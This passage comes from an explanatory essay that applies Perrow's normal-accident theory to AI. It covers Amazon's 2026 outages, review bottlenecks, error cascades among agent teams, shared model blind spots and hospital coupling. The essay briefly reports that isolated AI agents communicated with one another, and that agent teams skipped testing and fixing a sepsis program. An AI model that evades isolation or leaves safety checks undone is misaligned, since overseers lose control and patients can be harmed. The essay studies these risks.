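Companies also cut staff for other reasons. Jassy later attributed the October layoffs to culture and to growing too fast during the pandemic, and Amazon had already cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. The ActivTrak figures compare workers before and after adoption, so something else may have changed at the same time. Companies fairly clearly use AI to raise output and justify smaller workforces, but the evidence that this has made their systems more fragile is much weaker.

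### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives figures from press reports for two of them. On 2 March, customers saw the wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost another 6.3 million orders to a six-hour outage.

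The Financial Times obtained a note that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note's description of a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage. In the note, Amazon listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors and acknowledged that safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established. The Financial Times reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

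Amazon rejected the newspaper's account. It said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one person's error have such a broad impact.

That distinction is only partly convincing. The AI tool contributed to the error by giving the bad advice. But the engineer could have read the same outdated page without AI, and the mistake became an outage because nothing contained it. If Amazon's account is right, AI added a small failure to a system that was already tightly coupled. The internal note suggests that AI played a larger part over several months, though it does not show how many outages Amazon would have had without AI.

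Amazon responded by slowing down changes to about 335 critical systems. For 90 days, engineers had to follow stricter reviews and document their changes more fully, a policy that internal documents called "controlled friction". Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements specifically for AI-assisted work, but the policy suggests that managers thought changes were reaching critical systems too easily.

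In a similar but smaller dispute, an AWS tool that helps customers track their costs failed in one region in December 2025. The Financial Times blamed AI, but Amazon said that someone had set access permissions wrongly and that this could happen with any tool. Amazon then required a second person's review for access to live systems.

Companies that use AI heavily can also have outages for other reasons. Microsoft's e-mail and messaging services failed on 12 and 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage*, Microsoft traced the failure to network changes and said AI agents were not involved. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counts seven organisations that had major outages within five days that month, and believes all the outages arose in systems that people had designed and tested in the old way.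 To show that AI makes outages more common, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without it.

### Skills and methods that fall out of use

For many AI tools, the obvious substitute is doing the work by hand. This works only if people still know how and the organisation has kept the forms, phone numbers and access they need. A manual method can decay for years without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it while the tool works.

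Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that people who only approve a machine's actions stop paying attention and eventually lose the skill to supervise it. According to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*, when AI writes code faster than people can read it, a company may have no engineer who fully understands the system. Because of this "comprehension debt", when something new goes wrong, engineers have to read thousands of lines of code before they can fix it.

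Neither article measures how much skill people lose. Researchers could measure this by taking the tool away from people who have used it for months and comparing their performance with that of similar people who have worked without it. They would also need to separate people who once had the skill from those who never learned it, because practice might restore a forgotten skill fairly quickly, while someone who never had it would need teaching from the beginning.

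Losing a skill may do little harm if another tool can replace it. Few shop assistants can add a long column of prices in their heads, but a spare calculator is cheap. Similarly, a second AI tool from another supplier may be a better fallback than a method that staff only half remember. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to judge whether the tool is right. An engineer who does not understand a network cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible wrong one, or decide which of two tools is right when they disagree.

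### More output for the same reviewers

If a reviewer has a fixed number of hours, doubling the number of items halves the time for each one. The reviewer can instead keep the same standard and let a queue form, but queues grow surprisingly fast. In the simplest mathematical model, items arrive at random, a reviewer can handle *c* of them a day on average, and *a* arrive each day. The average time from arrival to decision is then 1/(*c* − *a*) days. For a reviewer who can handle ten a day:

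| Items arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |

Increasing arrivals from 9 to 9.5 items a day, a rise of under 6 per cent, doubles the time each item takes to get through. At ten a day or more, the queue grows without limit.

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, ran into this problem in 2026. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 to 20,569 in the eight years to September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in the next two years. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support requests.

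ArXiv's moderators could already restrict unusually prolific authors, but AI tools raised the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time with poor papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers by other authors can wait days or weeks. The authors' only connection is that they depend on the same moderators. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. This may mean that much of the growth comes from people who submit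 only one or two papers a month.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is holding science to the pace at which its volunteers can review, to preserve its old review system. Scientists who use AI and automated laboratories can now get results in days instead of months, and a limit on papers also holds back good work. The objection is fair, since reviewers are a bottleneck only if a person has to check every item. AI could do some of the checking, especially where there is a clear test, such as whether a program runs. Deciding whether a paper adds anything worthwhile is harder, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that helped write it.

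A repository can let papers wait, but when work is urgent, people may approve it without checking it properly. Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 whose software involved no AI. It halted so often and gave such unclear error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Flaws in the software led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

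### Workarounds that hide the strain

If AI reduces time, slack and skill, managers might expect to see performance decline. They may not, because workers compensate. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with machines, described a sequence that often follows when an organisation introduces advanced but opaque technology. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies it to generative AI. One of Allspaw's examples concerns the engineers who respond when an online service fails:

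1. The technology provides a new ability. An AI agent can summarise alerts and suggest what has gone wrong.
2. Expectations rise, and the technology brings new complications. The company wants faster repairs, but some of the agent's suggestions are wrong in ways that are hard to notice.
3. People find workarounds. Experienced engineers check the agent's conclusions and learn to trust it more for timelines than for causes.
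4. The complications and workarounds are side effects that the designers did not foresee. Newer engineers, who lack the knowledge to check the agent, come to rely on it for their diagnoses.
5. An unexpected case defeats the workarounds. The agent leaves a crucial signal out of its summary, and an engineer applies the wrong remedy.
6. The workarounds had made the system look sound from a distance, so people blame human error.

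Checking the agent's work takes time, but the company never counted that time as part of the job. A manager who sees engineers finishing early may give them more work, unknowingly removing the checking time that made the tool safe to use. Allspaw describes the same problem with AI-written code. As the volume grows, developers start to skim the code because others already expect the higher output.

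Allspaw's examples are hypothetical, so they show how such a failure could happen but not how often it does. The later steps are not inevitable. If engineers tell managers about their workarounds, the company can allow time for checking or ask the supplier to fix the tool. This is easier when people can admit that a popular new tool is causing extra work.

### How AI can loosen coupling

AI can also give people more time by finding faults before they do harm. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents an AWS tool that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find very rare bugs. An AI agent writes a formal description of what a program should do and tries to check the program against it. When the agent finds a possible bug, it writes a test to demonstrate it and proposes a fix. MarketBeat reports that the tool found nearly 800 reproducible bugs, some of which could destroy data, in 22 widely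 used open-source databases and storage systems.

AWS has used the tool to find and fix bugs in DynamoDB. The faults the tool looks for include timing faults like the one that caused the 2025 DynamoDB outage. If engineers find such a fault before it causes an outage, they have days or weeks to repair it instead of minutes.

Agents can also substitute for human labour. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on it. Agents would respond first to every fault, collect the evidence, repair what they could, and call a person only for something new. A fault at night would then have less time to spread, because agents could start work before an engineer was awake.

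AI may also give an organisation more ways to do a task. If the only employee who can translate a supplier's letters is ill, a model can draft the translation. If a program that converts files breaks, a model can write a temporary replacement. Spare capacity becomes cheaper too, since a company pays employees while they wait for work but may pay for an agent only when it runs. A substitute can still fail along with the system it replaces if both depend on the same supplier or data.

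Hochstein expects agents to repair many faults successfully, but predicts that they will one day meet one they cannot handle and make it worse. Engineers would join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done. They might even have to fight agents that kept intervening. This is a forecast, but average results could easily hide such a failure among the successful repairs.

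Suppose a company has 100 faults a year and its engineers take an hour to repair each one. AI agents then take over, and they repair 95 of the faults in five minutes each but make the other five last six hours each. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 38. But if the company has a buffer that lasts two hours, such as batteries or stock, five faults a year will outlast it, whereas none did before. The agents would have made the service more reliable on average but also more likely to have a serious failure.

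### One team with a 30 per cent saving

Whether AI tightens or loosens coupling depends largely on whether an organisation keeps the time saved as slack or uses it to produce more. In an invented example, a payroll team has ten people who each work 40 hours a week, and its work takes all 400 hours. A new AI tool cuts the time needed by 30 per cent, to 280 hours. The table compares four ways to use the saving. Except in the first column, the table gives the backlog as the hours needed to clear it with the tool working.

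| | Before AI | Ten people, same output | Eight people, same output | Seven people, same output | Ten people, 43% more output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available per week | 400 | 400 | 320 | 280 | 400 |
| Hours needed per week | 400 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 400 |
| Spare hours | 0 | 120 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Backlog after two people miss a week | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Backlog after the tool fails for a week | None, as there is no tool | 0 | 56 | 84 | 120 |

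If all ten people stay and output does not rise, the team is more loosely coupled than before. Everyone still gets paid on time if two people fall ill or the whole team works by hand for a week. With seven people, or with ten people and more output, the team has no more slack than it started with, and it can now fail when the AI does. It also needs overtime or outside help to clear a backlog.

If the company keeps everyone, it saves nothing on wages, which a firm with cheaper competitors may be unable to afford. But it could keep part of the slack instead. With eight people, it cuts the wage bill by a fifth and still has 40 spare hours a week, enough to clear the backlog from a week without the tool in about a week and a half.

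These figures hold only if people can still do the work by hand as fast as before. If they are out of practice and a week's work now takes 500 hours by hand, the team of ten finishes only 80 per cent of it while the tool is down. Once the tool is back, the team uses its spare hours to clear the rest in about half a week. The team of seven finishes 56 per cent and never catches up. Slack can therefore make up for some loss of skill, as long as managers do not fill the spare hours with other work.

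Spare staff help much less when a fault does its damage in minutes. If the tool sent thousands of wrong payments as quickly as Knight's program placed orders, ten people could do little more than seven to stop it. The team would need to use some of the time the tool saved to build and test an automatic limit that stops payments when the total looks wrong.

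## How AI adds hidden interactions and shared errors

An automatic limit on payments stops only the kind of failure its designers anticipated. AI can also cause failures that nobody expected, by connecting work that used to be separate and by giving many people the same wrong answer. In Perrow's terms, both effects make a system more complex and move it to the right on the chart.

### Early applications of Perrow's theory to AI

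Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI systems meet all of Perrow's conditions. Their workings are opaque, many of them act quickly within large networks, and safety devices add parts that can fail unnoticed. Maas also worried that if nobody can tell why a model gave an answer, people may not recognise near misses and learn from them, so a serious failure may come with little warning. Maas made an exception for AI whose output passes through slow human institutions, such as a court, which has time to question a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk.

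Alan Chan applied the theory to AI in 2021. According to Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, Chan says that designers choose which features of the world to include in a model, and may discover only after an accident that they left out an important one. Chan thinks the risk is greatest when both the AI and the organisation around it are complex and tightly coupled.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a checklist. They rate the coupling and the complexity around an AI component from 1 to 5. They also ask how long its output takes to have an effect, how much of the system people can observe, how often they do so, and how easily someone could correct a fault. An analyst repeats the exercise for each thing the AI can affect, such as a valve in a chemical plant and then the reaction downstream of it. The scores are judgements, as Perrow's placements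 were, but the questions about time and correction distinguish a model that advises from one that acts.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) considered the AI of the time highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected systems to become more tightly coupled as companies combined models, and thought an accident would then happen sooner or later.

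Their premise about chained models is out of date. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a commentary on their essay, already pointed to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to other services. Agents have gone much further, and according to Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) in *Worse Together*, programming tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. They cite a forecast that one such tool, Claude Code, would write more than 20 per cent of the public code changes on the website GitHub by the end of 2026.

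Chaining AI models gives failures more ways to spread, but it does not tighten coupling in Perrow's sense if, for example, an editor keeps one model's draft for a week before another model translates it.

Some of these routes are unplanned, so a diagram of the intended design would not show them. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and found in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

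### When an opaque model makes a system complex

Bianchi and colleagues base their claim about complexity mainly on opacity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to a new input. But opacity is about whether people can see how one part works, and Perrow's complexity is about how parts affect one another. Few people understand the circuits in a pocket calculator, yet when one breaks, people are seldom puzzled for long. An opaque model that only sorts someone's holiday photographs has few ways to affect anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly asks anyone who applies Perrow to a particular use of AI to describe the relevant interactions.

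Someone with a month to decide and another method to fall back on is loosely coupled to an algorithm, however little they understand it. Other writers confuse opacity with coupling. Reason quotes John Sviokla, who has a doctorate in management information systems, as saying that an algorithm he cannot look inside is "de facto tightly coupled", because he can only use it or reject it. Sviokla is right that opacity removes one useful option, repairing a faulty step and keeping the rest.

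Opacity leads to hidden interactions when a model replaces steps that people used to check. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation. Early systems identified the parts of speech, translated the words and then produced the right word forms, with a check on each component to stop errors from passing to the next. A single neural network now does the whole job, with no intermediate results to check.

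Replacing several checked steps with one AI model can make failures both rarer and harder to understand. Suppose that each of three steps introduces a mistake into 2 per cent of documents, and that the check after each step catches 80 per cent of those mistakes. About 1.2 per cent of documents then leave the system with a mistake. If a single model replaces the steps and their checks and makes mistakes in 2 per cent of documents, the result is worse, even though the model is as accurate as any one of the old steps. If it makes mistakes in only 1 per cent, the result is better, but staff who find a mistake can no longer trace it to a step.

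Hidden interactions also arise when one model does several jobs. Suppose a company uses the same model to answer customers and to sort complaints by urgency. If the supplier updates the model to make its replies friendlier, the update may also change which complaints the model marks as urgent. The staff who handle complaints may not know about the update.

Asking the model for an explanation may not help. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that an AI that reports only that something is wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island would probably have been better off with no indicator light for the relief valve than with one that misled them.

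### How one mistake spreads among agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent in a team starts with a false belief. They used six software frameworks for building teams of agents. Depending on the framework, agents pass work along a chain, take direction from a central agent, or can all see what the others write. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it.

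In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams that included a reviewer. Where all the agents saw one another's messages, this took at most about three message steps. In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

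A simple formula helps to explain the speed. Suppose that each colleague who repeats an error has a probability *β* of persuading an agent in the next round. If *k* colleagues repeat it, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*.

For teams in which everyone hears everyone, Xie and colleagues estimated *β*, the chance that one teammate persuades an agent, at 0.37. At that rate, three teammates persuade an agent 75 per cent of the time and six do so 94 per cent of the time. Repetition therefore works like independent confirmation, even though every copy comes from the same notice.

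In their model, an error that few agents hold will spread if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, where *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the error and *ρ* measures how densely the team is connected. In a team of six who all hear one another, *ρ* is 5, so *βρ* is 1.85, well above the estimated *δ* of 0.025 for such teams. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes the same kind of boundary more generally, as the point where individually reliable agents become unstable as a group.

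The experiment shows how a trusted mistake spreads, but it doesn't measure how often agents make one. The researchers put the error into the instructions, which agents have good reason to believe. An outdated memo from a manager can mislead a human team too. A correction at step 2 left 1.0 rounds of contaminated work to undo, while a correction at step 6 left 3.9. That increase is partly true by definition, since a later correction gives the error more time to build up.

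*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) uses "cascade" differently, to mean all the work that follows from one agent's initial claim, whether right or wrong. The researchers recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on questions, programming and planning. Most cascades were small, but a few were very large. Within the range that fitted the pattern, cascades of at least ten times a given size were between 10 and 100 times as rare as cascades of at least that size.

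Cascades become rarer only slowly as their size increases. If 1 in 100 exceeds 50 steps, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would exceed 500. If sizes followed an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become rare, only 1 in 10²⁰ would exceed 500 steps. A manager who watched a few hundred ordinary cascades could easily misjudge the largest one to expect, although limits on the agents' capacity eventually cap the size.

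A large cascade may only mean that a problem is hard and needs a lot of work. But Venkatesh and Cui found that as groups grew, agents handed out tasks and contradicted one another more, without a matching increase in how much they combined their results. When the researchers prompted agents to combine results once the imbalance became too great, the groups completed more tasks. So the problem was at least partly how the groups organised their work, which people can change.

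### Safety problems that fall between jobs

A team can also fail even when every agent does its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. All agents in a team ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

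The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure that no program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing sepsis cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

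The teams usually missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents did. The table shows the difference in the share of cases caught, for five models from the AI company Anthropic.

| Model | Team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

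Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five, but greater ability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and popular articles were often misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An organisation therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or even tests of a team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

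Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Averaged over the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had done these three things. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

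This analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign the three behaviours at random. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. But trials of different team designs support the same conclusion. Group chats and reviews by other agents, even reviews focused on safety, did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it.

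The problem resembles the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which each decision looked reasonable to the person who made it. The experiment shows that dividing work among several agents can create a gap that one agent would have covered. This problem is also familiar in human teams, and the experiment included none for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI teams leave more gaps than human ones.

### Agents that work for different people

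Agents on a team share a task. Paliskara and colleagues instead studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers who shared a computing budget, programmers with changes waiting in a queue, patients who needed urgent appointments, and groups who ordered food or booked trips together. In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each person.

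This table gives the results for two Anthropic models in three settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The separate agents could communicate.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

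In the fourth setting, a single agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The reasons differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, direct messaging lowered the success rate of Opus 5 agents from 81 per cent to 69.5 per cent, perhaps because they could already share what they needed through the calendar and the patients' notes.

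Some group orders failed because of timing. A person's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases had it entered that agent's working text before the order went through. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, the request was honoured in 46 per cent of cases. Adding a rule that briefly held the order until the agent had read all its messages raised this to 73 per cent.

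Agents can also jointly break a shared rule while each follows its own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a customer who receives compensation from several service agents. If five agents may each pay up to $30 and company policy allows $100 per customer, the customer could receive $150 without any agent exceeding its own limit. A fixed program could make the same mistake, and a single shared record that blocks payments once they would total more than $100 would prevent it.

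Identical agents are also a problem because they tend to respond to the same evidence in the same way. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), every agent in all 24 groups made the same choice after seeing the same record of an earlier success. Drivers have this problem when they all take the same short cut after a traffic report, but their habits and information usually differ more.

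Putting one agent in charge solves some of these problems. Every version of a team leader that Paliskara and colleagues tried improved the results when agents shared a computing budget. Letting only a leader place the group orders made almost no difference. However, Xie and colleagues found that an error in the central agent reached all the others. This resembles Perrow's dilemma about central control and local judgement. A leader can notice problems that are no other agent's job, but the other agents need a way to notice the leader's mistakes.

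### The same mistake in many places

Organisations whose agents never exchange a message can still fail together if the agents depend on the same model. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "Strong Coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, but Perrow's theory treats closeness and similarity separately. Similar agents can make the same mistake even when months pass between their decisions.

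Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a good applicant is 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could discover the difference from its own records. With a shared model, applicants who are wrongly rejected by one employer can no longer turn to the other four.

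Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that models don't count as alike merely because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also substantially higher between accurate models, which suggests that mistakes become more alike as models improve. But accurate models may agree partly because they choose wrong answers that are nearly right. They also make fewer mistakes, so two of them may share fewer in total even if they agree more often when both are wrong.

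*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If each question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, two models would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote was still wrong on some of those. Shared mistakes only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models can also outvote a stronger one.

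Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

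*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some of the models' correlation probably comes from events that would have surprised any forecaster, so it does not all reflect similar training.

Sharing a model also has advantages. If it is better than the methods it replaces, there are fewer mistakes overall. The supplier can also correct a fault for everyone with one repair. The case for using different models is strongest where simultaneous failures do much more harm than the same number of failures at different times, such as when neighbouring hospitals normally take one another's patients.

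### Three reviewers with a common blind spot

Shared errors matter most when people count on one AI system to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, so all three miss the same 5 per cent of faults. They rarely all miss any of the other faults, so together they miss about 5.01 per cent, some 50 times as many as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still misses 10 per cent.

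| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three, with independent misses | 0.1% |
| Three, with a common blind spot | 5.01% |
| Four, with the same common blind spot | 5.00% |
| Two with the common blind spot and one independent reviewer who misses 20% | 1.05% |

As with spare safety devices, adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind helps very little. Replacing one of the original three with a reviewer who misses twice as many faults, but whose misses are independent of the others', reduces the number of faults that all three miss by almost four-fifths. The replacement could be a person, a model with different training or a simple program that tests the result. An organisation that chooses each reviewer for its individual accuracy could easily reject the one that would help most.

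AI reviewers with different names are not necessarily independent. One risk that Ma and colleagues list is "false corroboration", in which agents seem to confirm a claim separately but have all relied on one source. Three models can agree only because they read the same outdated manual. To test whether reviewers are independent, an organisation can give them all the same set of known faults and count the faults that all of them miss. With 1,000 faults, the count would be about one for the independent reviewers in the example and about 50 for those with the common blind spot. The test works only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.

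## Health care

Hospitals rely on staff to catch one another's mistakes. A pharmacist may question a doctor's prescription, and a nurse checks the drug again before giving it. AI is now used in much of this work. Experts disagree about how tightly coupled health care was without AI, and we need to know that to judge whether AI has tightened the coupling.

PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, has a summary of Perrow's book that describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled. Its test for tight coupling is whether a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. Surgery clearly meets this test, while a family doctor's patients can often wait a few days or see someone else.

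Cook and Rasmussen (2005) argue instead in *Going solid* that hospitals are usually loosely coupled, because each unit has its own staff and some freedom to manage its own work. If intensive care is full, a new patient can stay in the emergency department or the recovery room for a while. Both views can be right, since a single operation leaves little time for delay even when the rest of the hospital has plenty of slack.

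Other writers use "tight coupling" more loosely. *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation* (Ercole, 2026) calls health care "a tightly coupled system" of judgement, paperwork and coordination. This use is closer to what Perrow meant by complexity.

### How a full hospital becomes tightly coupled

At Three Mile Island, operators feared "going solid", when the pressurizer fills with water and has no steam left to absorb shocks. Cook and Rasmussen apply the phrase to a hospital with no free beds. Once every unit is full, none can absorb another's delays.

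In one reported case at a large American hospital, a nurse called the recovery room near the end of a routine operation to say that patient A was coming. The recovery room was full, partly because patient B was there waiting for an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed and well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but patient D was in the ward bed. Patient D was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him. Patient A had to stay in the operating theatre because patient D's relative had not arrived.

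The hospital remained solid for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched the expected end of each operation with another patient's expected discharge, and senior managers joined in moment-to-moment decisions about beds. In another case, staff cancelled an operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic, because the intensive care bed they expected did not become free. They had got used to starting operations before a bed was available.

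A shortage of beds also gives staff a reason to hide them. They may say a bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the place for someone due for surgery. These tactics help one unit but keep the hospital full.

Coupling can therefore change within days even if the building, staff and equipment stay the same. Cook and Rasmussen think that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to recover from, though it does not directly cause them. They support this with cases and a theoretical model, and acknowledge that little research existed on the subject.

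Some hospitals have moved closer to this state. According to *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital*, bed occupancy in the UK's National Health Service rose from 87.7 per cent in late 2010 to 92 per cent in late 2019. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds and the number of patients who need one varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. It would have too few beds about 9 per cent of the time if the average were 87.7 patients, and about 19 per cent of the time if it were 92. *Bed Blocking by Hospitalized Patients Awaiting Admission to Intramural Aftercare* warns against treating any one occupancy rate, such as 85 per cent, as safe everywhere, because the slack a hospital needs depends on how much demand and lengths of stay vary.

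Cook and Rasmussen attribute the loss of slack to modern management and information systems, which helped hospitals cut inefficiency. They cite a "law of stretched systems", which states that every system operates at its capacity and that people use any improvement to do more. They were writing in 2005 about ordinary software, but the same could happen with AI. If a model predicts discharges accurately, a hospital could arrange transport earlier and free beds sooner. It could also schedule more operations, counting on beds that are still occupied.

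### AI along one patient's path

Doctors have taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 per cent of American physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice in early 2026, up from 48 per cent in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81 per cent includes another 9 per cent who were unsure which tools their practice offered. By November, more than half of physicians in a survey by the software company Doximity said they used AI every day (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

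Hospitals also build AI into their electronic records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 per cent of American hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year. In the same national survey, 71 per cent used predictive models.

The table follows a patient from arrival to discharge. The percentages of physicians come from the American Medical Association. The figure for nurses comes from a March 2026 survey of 355 clinicians for the publisher Wolters Kluwer, described in TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*. The radiology example is from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*.

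| Step | Use of AI | Delay, check or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and monitoring | Predictive models estimate which patients may deteriorate. | Adds a check, but also alerts that staff must find time to answer |
| Test | Generative models draft reports on scans. | Removes writing time; the radiologist still checks each report |
| Diagnosis | 17% of physicians use AI to help them diagnose. | Adds a second opinion |
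| Order | 28% of physicians use AI to write up visits, charts or billing codes, and other staff may act on these records. | Removes the doctor's own writing and adds a draft to check |
| Drug | 37% of nurses use generative AI to check drug interactions. | Adds a check, or replaces a question to the pharmacist |
| Discharge | 30% of physicians use AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. | Removes writing time, which may free a bed sooner, and adds a draft to check |

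In most of these uses, AI mainly shortens the time staff spend writing and searching, and a person still checks the output before it affects the patient. That check may still weaken. A doctor who writes a note may notice that one symptom does not fit the diagnosis, but might miss it when skimming a fluent AI draft.

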